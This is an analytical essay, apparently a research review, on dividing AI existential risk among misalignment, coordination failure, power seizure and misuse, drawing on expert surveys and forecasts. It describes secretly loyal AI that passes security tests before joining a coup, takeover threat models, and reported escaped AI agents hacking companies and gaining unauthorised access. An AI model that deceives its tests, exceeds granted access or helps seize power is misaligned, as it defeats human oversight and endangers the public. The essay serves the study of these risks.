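Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect any leading AI company to pause or significantly slow development on its own because of such a policy. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage before its rivals do. But a pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them in its own research. How Anthropic's competitors respond will be more informative. If they hold back too, that would support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that restraint encourages restraint. If they use the pause to catch up, Anthropic will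 have more reason to make its next promise conditional.

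## Views that place the remaining risk elsewhere

Whoever controlled the company that won the race to superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful. Some researchers think that once AI systems did as they were told, the main danger would be a person or small group seizing this power. Others worry more about terrorists and lone attackers using obedient AI. Still others doubt that any of these dangers is likely to be existential, and would rather prepare society to absorb many kinds of shocks.

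### Seizing power with obedient AI

Taking over a country has always required help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

A head of government could replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. This could happen in the open, because each replacement might look like a way to save money.

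The head of an AI project could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to him or her. Military robots trained this way might pass every security test and then join a coup once the army had deployed them. If these systems helped train later ones, they could pass on that loyalty.

A few senior people in a company or government could also keep the best models for themselves. They would then have superhuman help with strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design that nobody else could match, and could build power until a coup was feasible.

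Better alignment makes it easier to seize power with AI, because a plotter needs systems that reliably follow orders. In the invented example used earlier, cutting the chance of misalignment from 50% to 20% lowered the total risk by 5.5 percentage points. Suppose that whenever AI is not misaligned, the chance of someone using it to seize power adds 8 points of risk. The same cut in misalignment then lowers the total risk by only about 3 points, from 22.9% to 19.8%.

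A seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Dictatorships have usually ended through revolt, mutiny, foreign war or the ruler's death. Loyal AI could suppress revolts, would not mutiny, and might carry out the ruler's instructions for centuries after the ruler died.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that such a coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. Even a slightly misaligned AI may keep the power, and the commenter added that an AI handing it over would suggest that alignment is working.

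### When a coup is a coordination failure

The plotters in a coup are able to work together, so any coordination failure is among the people who could have stopped them. Suppose that generals, judges and rival companies would win if they all resisted, but that each would be ruined by resisting alone. An enforceable promise to resist together would have saved them, so their defeat is a coordination failure. If the plotters' AI could defeat all of them combined, no promise would have helped, and the coup should be counted as a separate kind of risk.

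Whether a coup counts as a coordination failure also depends on when we ask. Years before anyone has the opportunity to stage one, even ambitious people might accept a binding rule against secret loyalties, because a rival is more likely to benefit from them. At that stage, the coup can be attributed to a failure to agree on the rule. Once somebody has the opportunity, that person will refuse the rule, and the same coup can be attributed to a conflict of interest.

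Davidson and colleagues recommend precautions that would work best if people adopted them early. They want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent parties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

### One project or several

A common proposal for ending the race is to merge the competing companies into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how a merger would affect both dangers.

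Merging Western AI companies into a single project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems.

Merging the West's AI projects into one would have an unclear effect on the race with China. The pooled computing power could give the United States a larger lead, and therefore more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the American models. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to slow down.

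A single project would more clearly raise the risk of a seizure of power. It would have no rival with the expertise to notice a secret loyalty, and no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The project's founders could try to compensate, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by banning it from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because a very powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling to survive.

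An international project might also end the race with China, but controlling it would bring even more power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI rapidly accelerates its own development, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is. A merger could reduce coordination failure's share of the risk while increasing the total, so a falling share is not a reliable measure of progress. Suppose that, with several projects, racing contributes 10 points of risk and seizure of power contributes 4, and that a merger changes these to 7 and 9. Coordination failure's share of the two falls from 71% to 44%, but their total rises from 14 points to 16.

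### Misuse by small groups

Sharing powerful AI widely protects people against a coup, but it also arms anyone who wants to do harm. Some people think such misuse would be the largest remaining risk once capable, obedient systems were cheap and common.

One argument is that misuse would come before misaligned superintelligence. An AI that is too weak to take over by itself can still do great damage if somebody directs it. People could also tell each new model to make itself superintelligent and destroy humanity, which would require no accidental flaw in its goals. Humanity would therefore face misaligned superintelligence only if it survived years of deliberate attacks. But the earlier attacks would make the later danger irrelevant only if they were existential, or at least bad enough to stop AI development, and most attacks, even very deadly ones, would be neither.

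A better argument is about numbers. If N groups have access and each has a chance p of causing an existential catastrophe in a given year, then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 1,000 groups each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. With 10,000 groups, it is about 10% a year, or 95% over 30 years. These figures assume that the groups act independently and that defences never improve. They also depend heavily on the one in 100,000 estimate, which may be too high because very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do are seldom competent. Still, even a tiny chance per group can add up to a large risk if the number of groups keeps growing.

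Better coordination could reduce this risk considerably. Governments could agree that every company selling synthetic DNA must screen orders for dangerous sequences. One country that allowed unscreened sales would undermine everyone else's efforts, so a catastrophe that began there would be partly a coordination failure. AI companies could also agree to delay the general release of models with dangerous abilities, which each might be unwilling to do on its own.

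No agreement can include people who want a catastrophe. It can only limit what they can get, and a single stolen model might be enough to cause one. If attacking were far easier than defending, even perfect cooperation among everyone else might not prevent one.

It is also unclear whether better alignment would help prevent misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that developers can't reliably train a model to refuse harmful requests, because the model lacks the context to tell which requests are harmful. For example, a model drafting a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks happen, such as email filters, secure software, and controls on the materials for biological weapons, and they want defenders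 to have the best AI.

Anthropic tried something like this in 2026. Its model Claude Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier systems, and could assemble complicated attacks on the world's most important software without human help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #164*, Anthropic first gave access only to a select group of cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair the software before attackers had anything similar. Schneier (2026) reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and has since fixed them.

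This is good evidence that AI can help defenders in computer security if they get it first. It is weaker evidence about biology, because vaccines reach people much more slowly than software updates reach computers. The head start also depended on exclusive access to a powerful model, which is one of the three routes to a coup. Restricting access to prevent misuse can therefore increase the risk of a seizure of power, while sharing access can reduce that risk but make misuse more likely.

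### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally to dividing up the remaining risk. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but they think its effects will arrive slowly because people and organisations take time to change. This would give society many chances to decide how much power AI gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable AI from becoming very powerful than rely on aligning it once it is. They want to give each system only the permissions its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically if it crosses a safety threshold. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

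Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly calm about commercial races. American steamboat and meatpacking companies once neglected safety because the harm fell on other people, and the races ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the outcome was worse for social media, partly because it is hard to prove which harms a platform caused. They think countries have less reason to race than companies do, since an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. There was no race in nuclear power comparable to the one to build nuclear weapons.

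Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that they think it might turn out to be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. Similarly, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that the asteroid YR4 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this kind of risk with nuclear war, where the risk is certainly above zero and more observation won't settle it.

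They give no probability of catastrophe, because they think there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to calculate one. They are more worried about inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy, which they consider very serious but unlikely to be existential. Someone who accepts their arguments will probably think that the total existential risk is small, and that misalignment and coordination failure each account for part of it.

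They mainly recommend resilience, the ability to keep functioning through a shock. Measures to build it include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, several independent regulators and wide access to AI for defence. They acknowledge that some of these measures, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to contain if they are wrong about the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new research organisation based on this view. They describe alignment as only one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected.

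### What 2026 does to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities improve quickly, so rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself refute them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong to believe that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs, but that the policies they recommend may be right for other reasons.

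The escapes from OpenAI's systems more directly challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that an AI will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones. The escaped agents hacked into other companies and gained access that nobody had given them. Limited permissions only work if the software enforcing them is secure, and models like Mythos are very good at finding insecure software. Still, society absorbed these shocks. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, treats the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as typical of the near future: "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

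theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, including managing other AI. This matters for safety as well as jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI, partly because poorly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. If AI became the better supervisor, the market would stop rewarding companies for keeping people in charge.

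Their position on self-improving AI has also become more cautious. In the 2025 guide, they argued that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement, though he was not very worried about that possibility. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In the first, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

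Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a larger gap for the question of shares, because wars between states and many kinds of coup depend on military AI. Their essay is therefore a stronger argument against worrying about commercial accidents than about a ruler with a robot army.

### How the categories change the answer

To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 points of existential risk remain after alignment has partly succeeded, and that each catastrophe has only one cause. Misalignment accounts for 7 points, coordination failure between rivals for 6, seizure of power for 5 and misuse for 2.

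| How an analyst classifies seizure and misuse | Misalignment | Coordination failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both separately | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Both as coordination failure, because others failed to unite against the culprits | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Both as misalignment, because the AI should have refused to help | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Seizure as coordination failure, misuse as misalignment | 45% | 55% | 0% |
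| As coordination failure only where a binding agreement would have prevented it (3 of the 7 points) | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The analysts agree about every danger, but their estimates of coordination failure's share range from 30% to 65% because they classify the dangers differently. A successful bioweapon attack can reasonably be called an alignment failure, since developers already treat training a model to refuse criminals as part of alignment. It is just as reasonable to call it a coordination failure, since governments never agreed to screen DNA orders.

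The last row best fits the strict definition of coordination failure, but it requires a judgement about which coups and attacks an agreement could have stopped. An analyst who thinks agreements would have stopped none of them would use the first row, where misalignment is slightly ahead. If the normal-technology view is right, all the points in the example might be a hundred times too high, but the percentages in the table would stay the same.

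## Surveys that asked experts which failure to expect

No published survey seems to have asked experts to divide up the existential risk that would remain if alignment partly succeeded. But since 2020 researchers have run at least six surveys on related questions, such as which AI catastrophe is most likely, how severe each risk is, or which work deserves more money. Estimating coordination failure's share from these answers requires extra assumptions, which often affect the estimate more than the answers do.

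### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

In August 2020, three researchers sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, at organisations such as MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had occurred. They could also put some of the probability on "other scenarios".

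| Scenario | What happens | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world | Technical misalignment |
| Influence-seeking systems | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they turn on people once they are capable enough | Technical misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence | Technical misalignment |
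| War | People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without advances in AI | Coordination failure, if some deal would have suited both sides better |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, other than in such a war | Usually neither |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Hardly anyone thought the five were about equally likely, even though their medians were similar. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Depending on the scenario, the typical answer was 9 to 18 percentage points from the average. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

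The respondents also weren't confident in their answers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined probability of 50%. This is more than the sum of the three separate medians, because medians can't simply be added when a few people give one scenario a very high probability. The averages, which can be added, were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other".

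These figures describe AI catastrophes in general, so misalignment accounts for a large share. The table below shows what would remain if alignment were partly solved. It starts from the averages, rounded to add up to 100%, and either cuts the three misaligned-AI scenarios by 60%, as in the invented example used earlier, or removes them altogether.

| | As surveyed | Misaligned-AI scenarios cut by 60% | Misaligned-AI scenarios removed |
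|---|---|---|---|
| Three misaligned-AI scenarios | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| War | 15% | 21% | 27% |
| Misuse | 15% | 21% | 27% |
| Other | 25% | 34% | 45% |

Coordination failure's share after the 60% cut is 21% if war is the only coordination failure, and 55% if everything under "other" counts too. The survey can't narrow this range, because most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. Critch did not publish the production web until 2021, so anyone who expected something like it in 2020 had to put it under "other" or choose a named scenario that didn't quite fit.

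The calculation also counts a takeover as misalignment alone, even if a race caused it, and it assumes that a world saved from takeover does not go to war later. Correcting either assumption would raise coordination failure's share.

The organisers defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. The organisers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but did not know whether respondents had read the question that way. They also said that the scenarios might overlap, and that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

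*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a survey done a few months after the first. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at much the same organisations, as well as at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, in the first case because humanity did too little technical safety research, and in the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

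For the research question, respondents had to compare the real future with one in which ten thousand well-coordinated researchers had worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built AGI. The average answer was about 30% for too little research (median 20%) and about 40% for unintended behaviour (median 30%).

If an enormous research effort would prevent 30 of the 40 points, one could attribute the other 10 to misaligned systems that better research would not have prevented, perhaps because developers were in too much of a hurry to use it. On that reading, a quarter of the risk from misalignment, or a third if we use the medians, would come from people failing to apply what they know.

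Some of the comments support this reading. A respondent who answered 10% and 12% explained that the people who build AGI might not follow the research's recommendations. Another, who answered 15% and 30%, imagined the ten thousand researchers handing over a blueprint that the developers might ignore. This respondent would have given about the same answer to both questions if the researchers had built the AI themselves.

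Other comments undermine it. The respondent with one of the widest gaps, 26% and 66%, gave three reasons: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always reduce capability somewhat, so that competition leads to doom, or alignment might be impossible. Only the point about competition is clearly a coordination failure. Another respondent gave a higher figure for research than for the other question, 10% against 5%, because so much technical work might also fix coordination failures such as nuclear war or the production web. The imagined research effort also assumed coordination, since, as one respondent noticed, a civilisation willing to pause everything for it would already have solved most of the problem.

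Even without these difficulties, the gap could measure only the coordination failures that lead to misaligned AI. The question about unintended behaviour would not cover a case in which rival governments ruined the world with AI systems that did exactly as they were told.

Bensinger guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to something close to the research question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. So people inside a small field can misjudge what their colleagues think, which is a good reason to run surveys. However, 19 respondents are too few to say much about the field.

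Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the commercial race that followed, which has given people far more evidence about how developers behave under pressure. The surveys show that specialists were already divided by then. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. The organisers thought this might be because respondents had come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

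### How bad is "catastrophic"?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

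For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a world where companies and governments take "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks that bear directly on the split. The risk definitions are shortened from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

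| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can cause mass harm, for instance through weapons, hacking or deception | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | AI that acts against human goals, especially those of its designers or users | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states that race each other and release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
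| Governance failure | Regulation and oversight that don't keep up with AI | 14% | at least 5% |

The study also covered multi-agent risks, which include conflict and collusion between AI systems. The chance of catastrophe from these remained at least 5% under pragmatic measures, as it did for all 24 risks in the study.

Misalignment and competition come out almost equal under business as usual, but the study doesn't support assigning half the blame to each. Competitive dynamics, as defined here, is dangerous because it leads people to release unsafe systems, and some of those systems would be misaligned. A single catastrophe could therefore count under competition, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks overlap, but they did not ask how likely several were to occur together, so the size of the combined part, in the terms of the invented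 example, is unknown.

The two figures also came from partly different people, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals and 68 in competitive dynamics. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so a small difference between the two figures would not show that one risk is larger.

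Pragmatic measures cut the figure for competition by more than half and the figure for misalignment by slightly less than half. The experts may consider racing the easier problem, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these measures short, and they admit that different experts may have imagined different policies. The measures also apply to every risk at once, so finding out what remains after progress on alignment alone would require a separate question.

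The biggest obstacle to using these numbers is that the study's "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost, even though $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Covid-19 passed both thresholds without threatening humanity's long-term future.

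The split between causes may be different for existential disasters than for disasters of this size. If, to use invented numbers, one in ten catastrophes from misalignment were existential but only one in fifty from competition were, misalignment would account for about five times as much existential risk as competition, even though the two are nearly level in the table. Someone who expects racing to end in a world war might reverse the proportions. The study gives no reason to prefer either guess.

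The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition of catastrophe in its regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two futures. In one, progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid, and AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

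| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the figure for 2030 is a small fraction of those in the Delphi study. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the panels and questions also differed.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of that risk for each respondent. The median share among experts was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

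This share is of a different kind, since it separates AI from everything else without dividing the AI part further. But it has the same labeling problem. For example, it is unclear whether a war that killed a billion people would count as an AI catastrophe if two countries used obedient AI to fight it. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Some coordination failures may therefore be counted in AI's two thirds and others in the remaining third.

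The difference between the two futures is more informative. The forecast risk by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, so 80% of the risk in the rapid future would be attributable to speed. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If racing causes the speed, much of that 80% is due to coordination failure. But AI might advance quickly without any race, or slowly because the technology proved harder than expected, so 80% is more of an upper limit on coordination failure's share than an estimate of it.

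Counting deaths also leaves out a permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive, and gradual disempowerment in which people live comfortably. On a separate question about politics, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The question did not cover whether those countries would later recover, as others have.

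### Who answers

Most people who agree to answer long questionnaires about AI catastrophes are already worried about them. The clearest case is a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine respondents allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

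The organisers asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to each danger "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". They did not ask how this risk divides between causes. AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources directed to it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

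Respondents could also pick up to three kinds of work they thought deserved significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, and efforts to influence companies. Relations between China and the United States also ranked near the top. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

This result doesn't show which danger respondents think is larger. Someone might believe that misalignment accounts for 80% of the risk and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere, because misalignment already gets most of the money. A human takeover also isn't usually a coordination failure in the strict sense. The preference for political work is more relevant to the question, but a person can support political work mainly to stop misaligned AI, as MIRI does. One respondent wrote that competition between companies and countries means somebody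 will build superintelligence, and that people could not keep control of something so much more capable than themselves. That answer includes both coordination failure and misalignment, which counting votes would not separate.

The survey drew sharp objections when the organisers published it. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular cluster of ideas, given them a reading list of memos, several of which promoted work on human takeover, and then presented their answers as what leaders in the field think. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had pushed memos about the dangers of aligned AI up the list. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the memos, but it doesn't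 address the complaint about who was invited.

Another commenter named several schools of thought that a representative sample would need, including MIRI, the movement to pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers who study multi-agent and political risks. Someone who had been there thought about half of these were decently represented. Which groups were represented matters a good deal for the split, because researchers who study multi-agent and political risks are the most likely to attribute a large share of the risk to coordination failure.

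The wording was also ambiguous. A respondent who wanted the whole field to grow could favor more of everything, but one who imagined a fixed budget had to favor less of something. A mixture of these two readings might fully explain an average as close to zero as −0.14, but it is less likely to explain the +0.78.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader survey, which provides a check. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers, whether or not they had ever shown an interest in risk, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

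| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

The twenty-to-one ratio of answers about alignment and control to answers about geopolitics is weak evidence of how the risk divides between alignment failure and coordination failure. Other categories also relate to competition, including profit-driven development (3.2%), problems with regulation (4.0%) and the speed of development (1.6%). The alignment category also isn't limited to catastrophes. One researcher in it was worried about people using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with their interests.

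O'Donovan and colleagues take the results as a sign that AI researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but about half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, which seems at odds with that view. They also criticise earlier surveys for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophes, which they think hides how uncertain and varied opinions are. But their own question allows only one worry, so a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction but sees misinformation every day might well write "misinformation". The answers are also more than two years old, and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey.

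Still, the specialists in the smaller surveys clearly don't represent AI researchers in general. This is a strong reason to distrust their estimates of the total risk, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of how the risk divides, because a person can exaggerate two dangers equally and get the proportion right. Researchers who dismiss both dangers have no opinion about the proportion. Selection would distort the split if a survey's organisers invited one school of thought and left out its rivals, which is what the commenters complained about.

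### A question that would measure the split

A better survey would specify the kind of partial success and cover only existential catastrophes. Respondents could estimate how much the risk would fall without alignment failure, without coordination failure, and without either. They should not be asked to label catastrophes by cause, because each respondent would label those with two causes according to preference.

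Four probabilities are enough to calculate coordination failure's share of the risk. Suppose someone puts the remaining risk at 20%, and thinks it would be 12% without misalignment, 9% without coordination failure and 5% without either. Coordination failure then has an attributable fraction of 55% and a Shapley share of 60% of the removable risk. The 5 points that can't be removed would come from other causes. The organisers could publish all of these figures and let readers choose which measure to use.

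They could put the same questions to safety researchers, experts on international relations and forecasters with good records, to see whether the split depends on who answers. They could also repeat them for a world where every AI system obeys its principal, though the answers about misalignment should then be close to zero. For a world where alignment works only at a cost and only up to a point, the wording might be:

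*Suppose that by 2030 developers can reliably make AI systems as capable as the best human experts do what their users intend. The methods are public, but they add 10% to the time and cost of development, and nobody is obliged to use them. Nobody knows whether they will work on much more capable systems. In each answer, include indirect effects, such as extra time for safety research.*

1. *What is the probability that, by 2100, humanity will be extinct or will have permanently lost most of what its future could have been?*
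2. *What would it be if the methods also worked on AI systems of any capability, at no extra cost, and every developer used them?*
3. *What would it be if the methods stayed as described, but companies and governments could make and enforce any agreement about AI that left all of them better off?*
4. *What would it be if both of these changes happened?*

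## Individual forecasters who published separate figures

At least six people have given separate probabilities for AI takeover and for other AI catastrophes. Their figures don't isolate coordination failure, because the other catastrophes include coups and terrorism, among other things. None of the six published a calculation of how each category's share of the risk would change if alignment research made takeover less likely, but their figures can be used to make one.

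Christiano gave the most detailed breakdown in April 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 22 percentage points, with 15 from AI that people build and 7 from smarter AI that those systems build later. Another 9 points came from most humans dying without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war. The last 15 came from other permanent damage during a period of rapid change, such as a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy".

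The blogger Scott Alexander published the newest separate figures in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past that point will want to eliminate people. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way. The 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, so it adds 24 points, for a total of 44%. Alexander also describes 20% as his overall probability of doom, but that number alone omits more than half of the total risk.

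In a 2024 post, Critch estimated a 35% chance of extinction through an early loss of control, and a further 50% chance of extinction after people gradually cede the economy to machines. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, Charbel Raphael also considered the slower route much more likely than a direct takeover. A commenter who replied to Christiano and a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book were less worried about other catastrophes in absolute terms.

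| Forecaster | Date | AI takeover | Other AI catastrophes | What the second figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | 24% | Most humans dying without a takeover, or other irreversible damage |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | 2023 | 24% | 7% | Misuse of AI, for instance to make weapons |
| Critch | 2024 | 35% | 50% | Extinction by about 2050 after people gradually cede control |
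| Reviewer of the book | 2025 | 2.6% | about 8% | Use of AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future |
| Charbel Raphael | Undated | about 10% | about 40% | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 20% | 24% | Permanent loss of potential through partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime, a bioweapon or nuclear war |

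### Where each forecaster draws the line

Critch's two figures can be added because Critch counts each mixed case under only one of them. If people lose control of an AI and an automated economy then kills them, the case falls under the 35%, since nobody could have prevented the deaths once control was gone. This is the labelling rule from the invented example, with misalignment taking priority. Someone with the same beliefs who gave priority to the economic process would get a larger second figure.

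Critch expected most of the 35% to become unavoidable before 2030, and most of the 50% between 2030 and 2040. An early version of the post incorrectly gave 80% of the 50 points as 44%. This has since been corrected to 40%, and the error doesn't affect the total.

The commenter on Christiano's post gave a 60% chance that AI or people would solve alignment before AI took over the world. The commenter also gave misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and reserved 33% for futures that fit none of these categories. This gives takeover 24% (0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4) and misuse 7% (0.67 × 0.1). The commenter was more sceptical than Christiano of catastrophes without a takeover, and thought the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover, because nothing outside the process would correct it. But the 33% reserve is larger than the two risks combined, and could well include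 a slow economic catastrophe.

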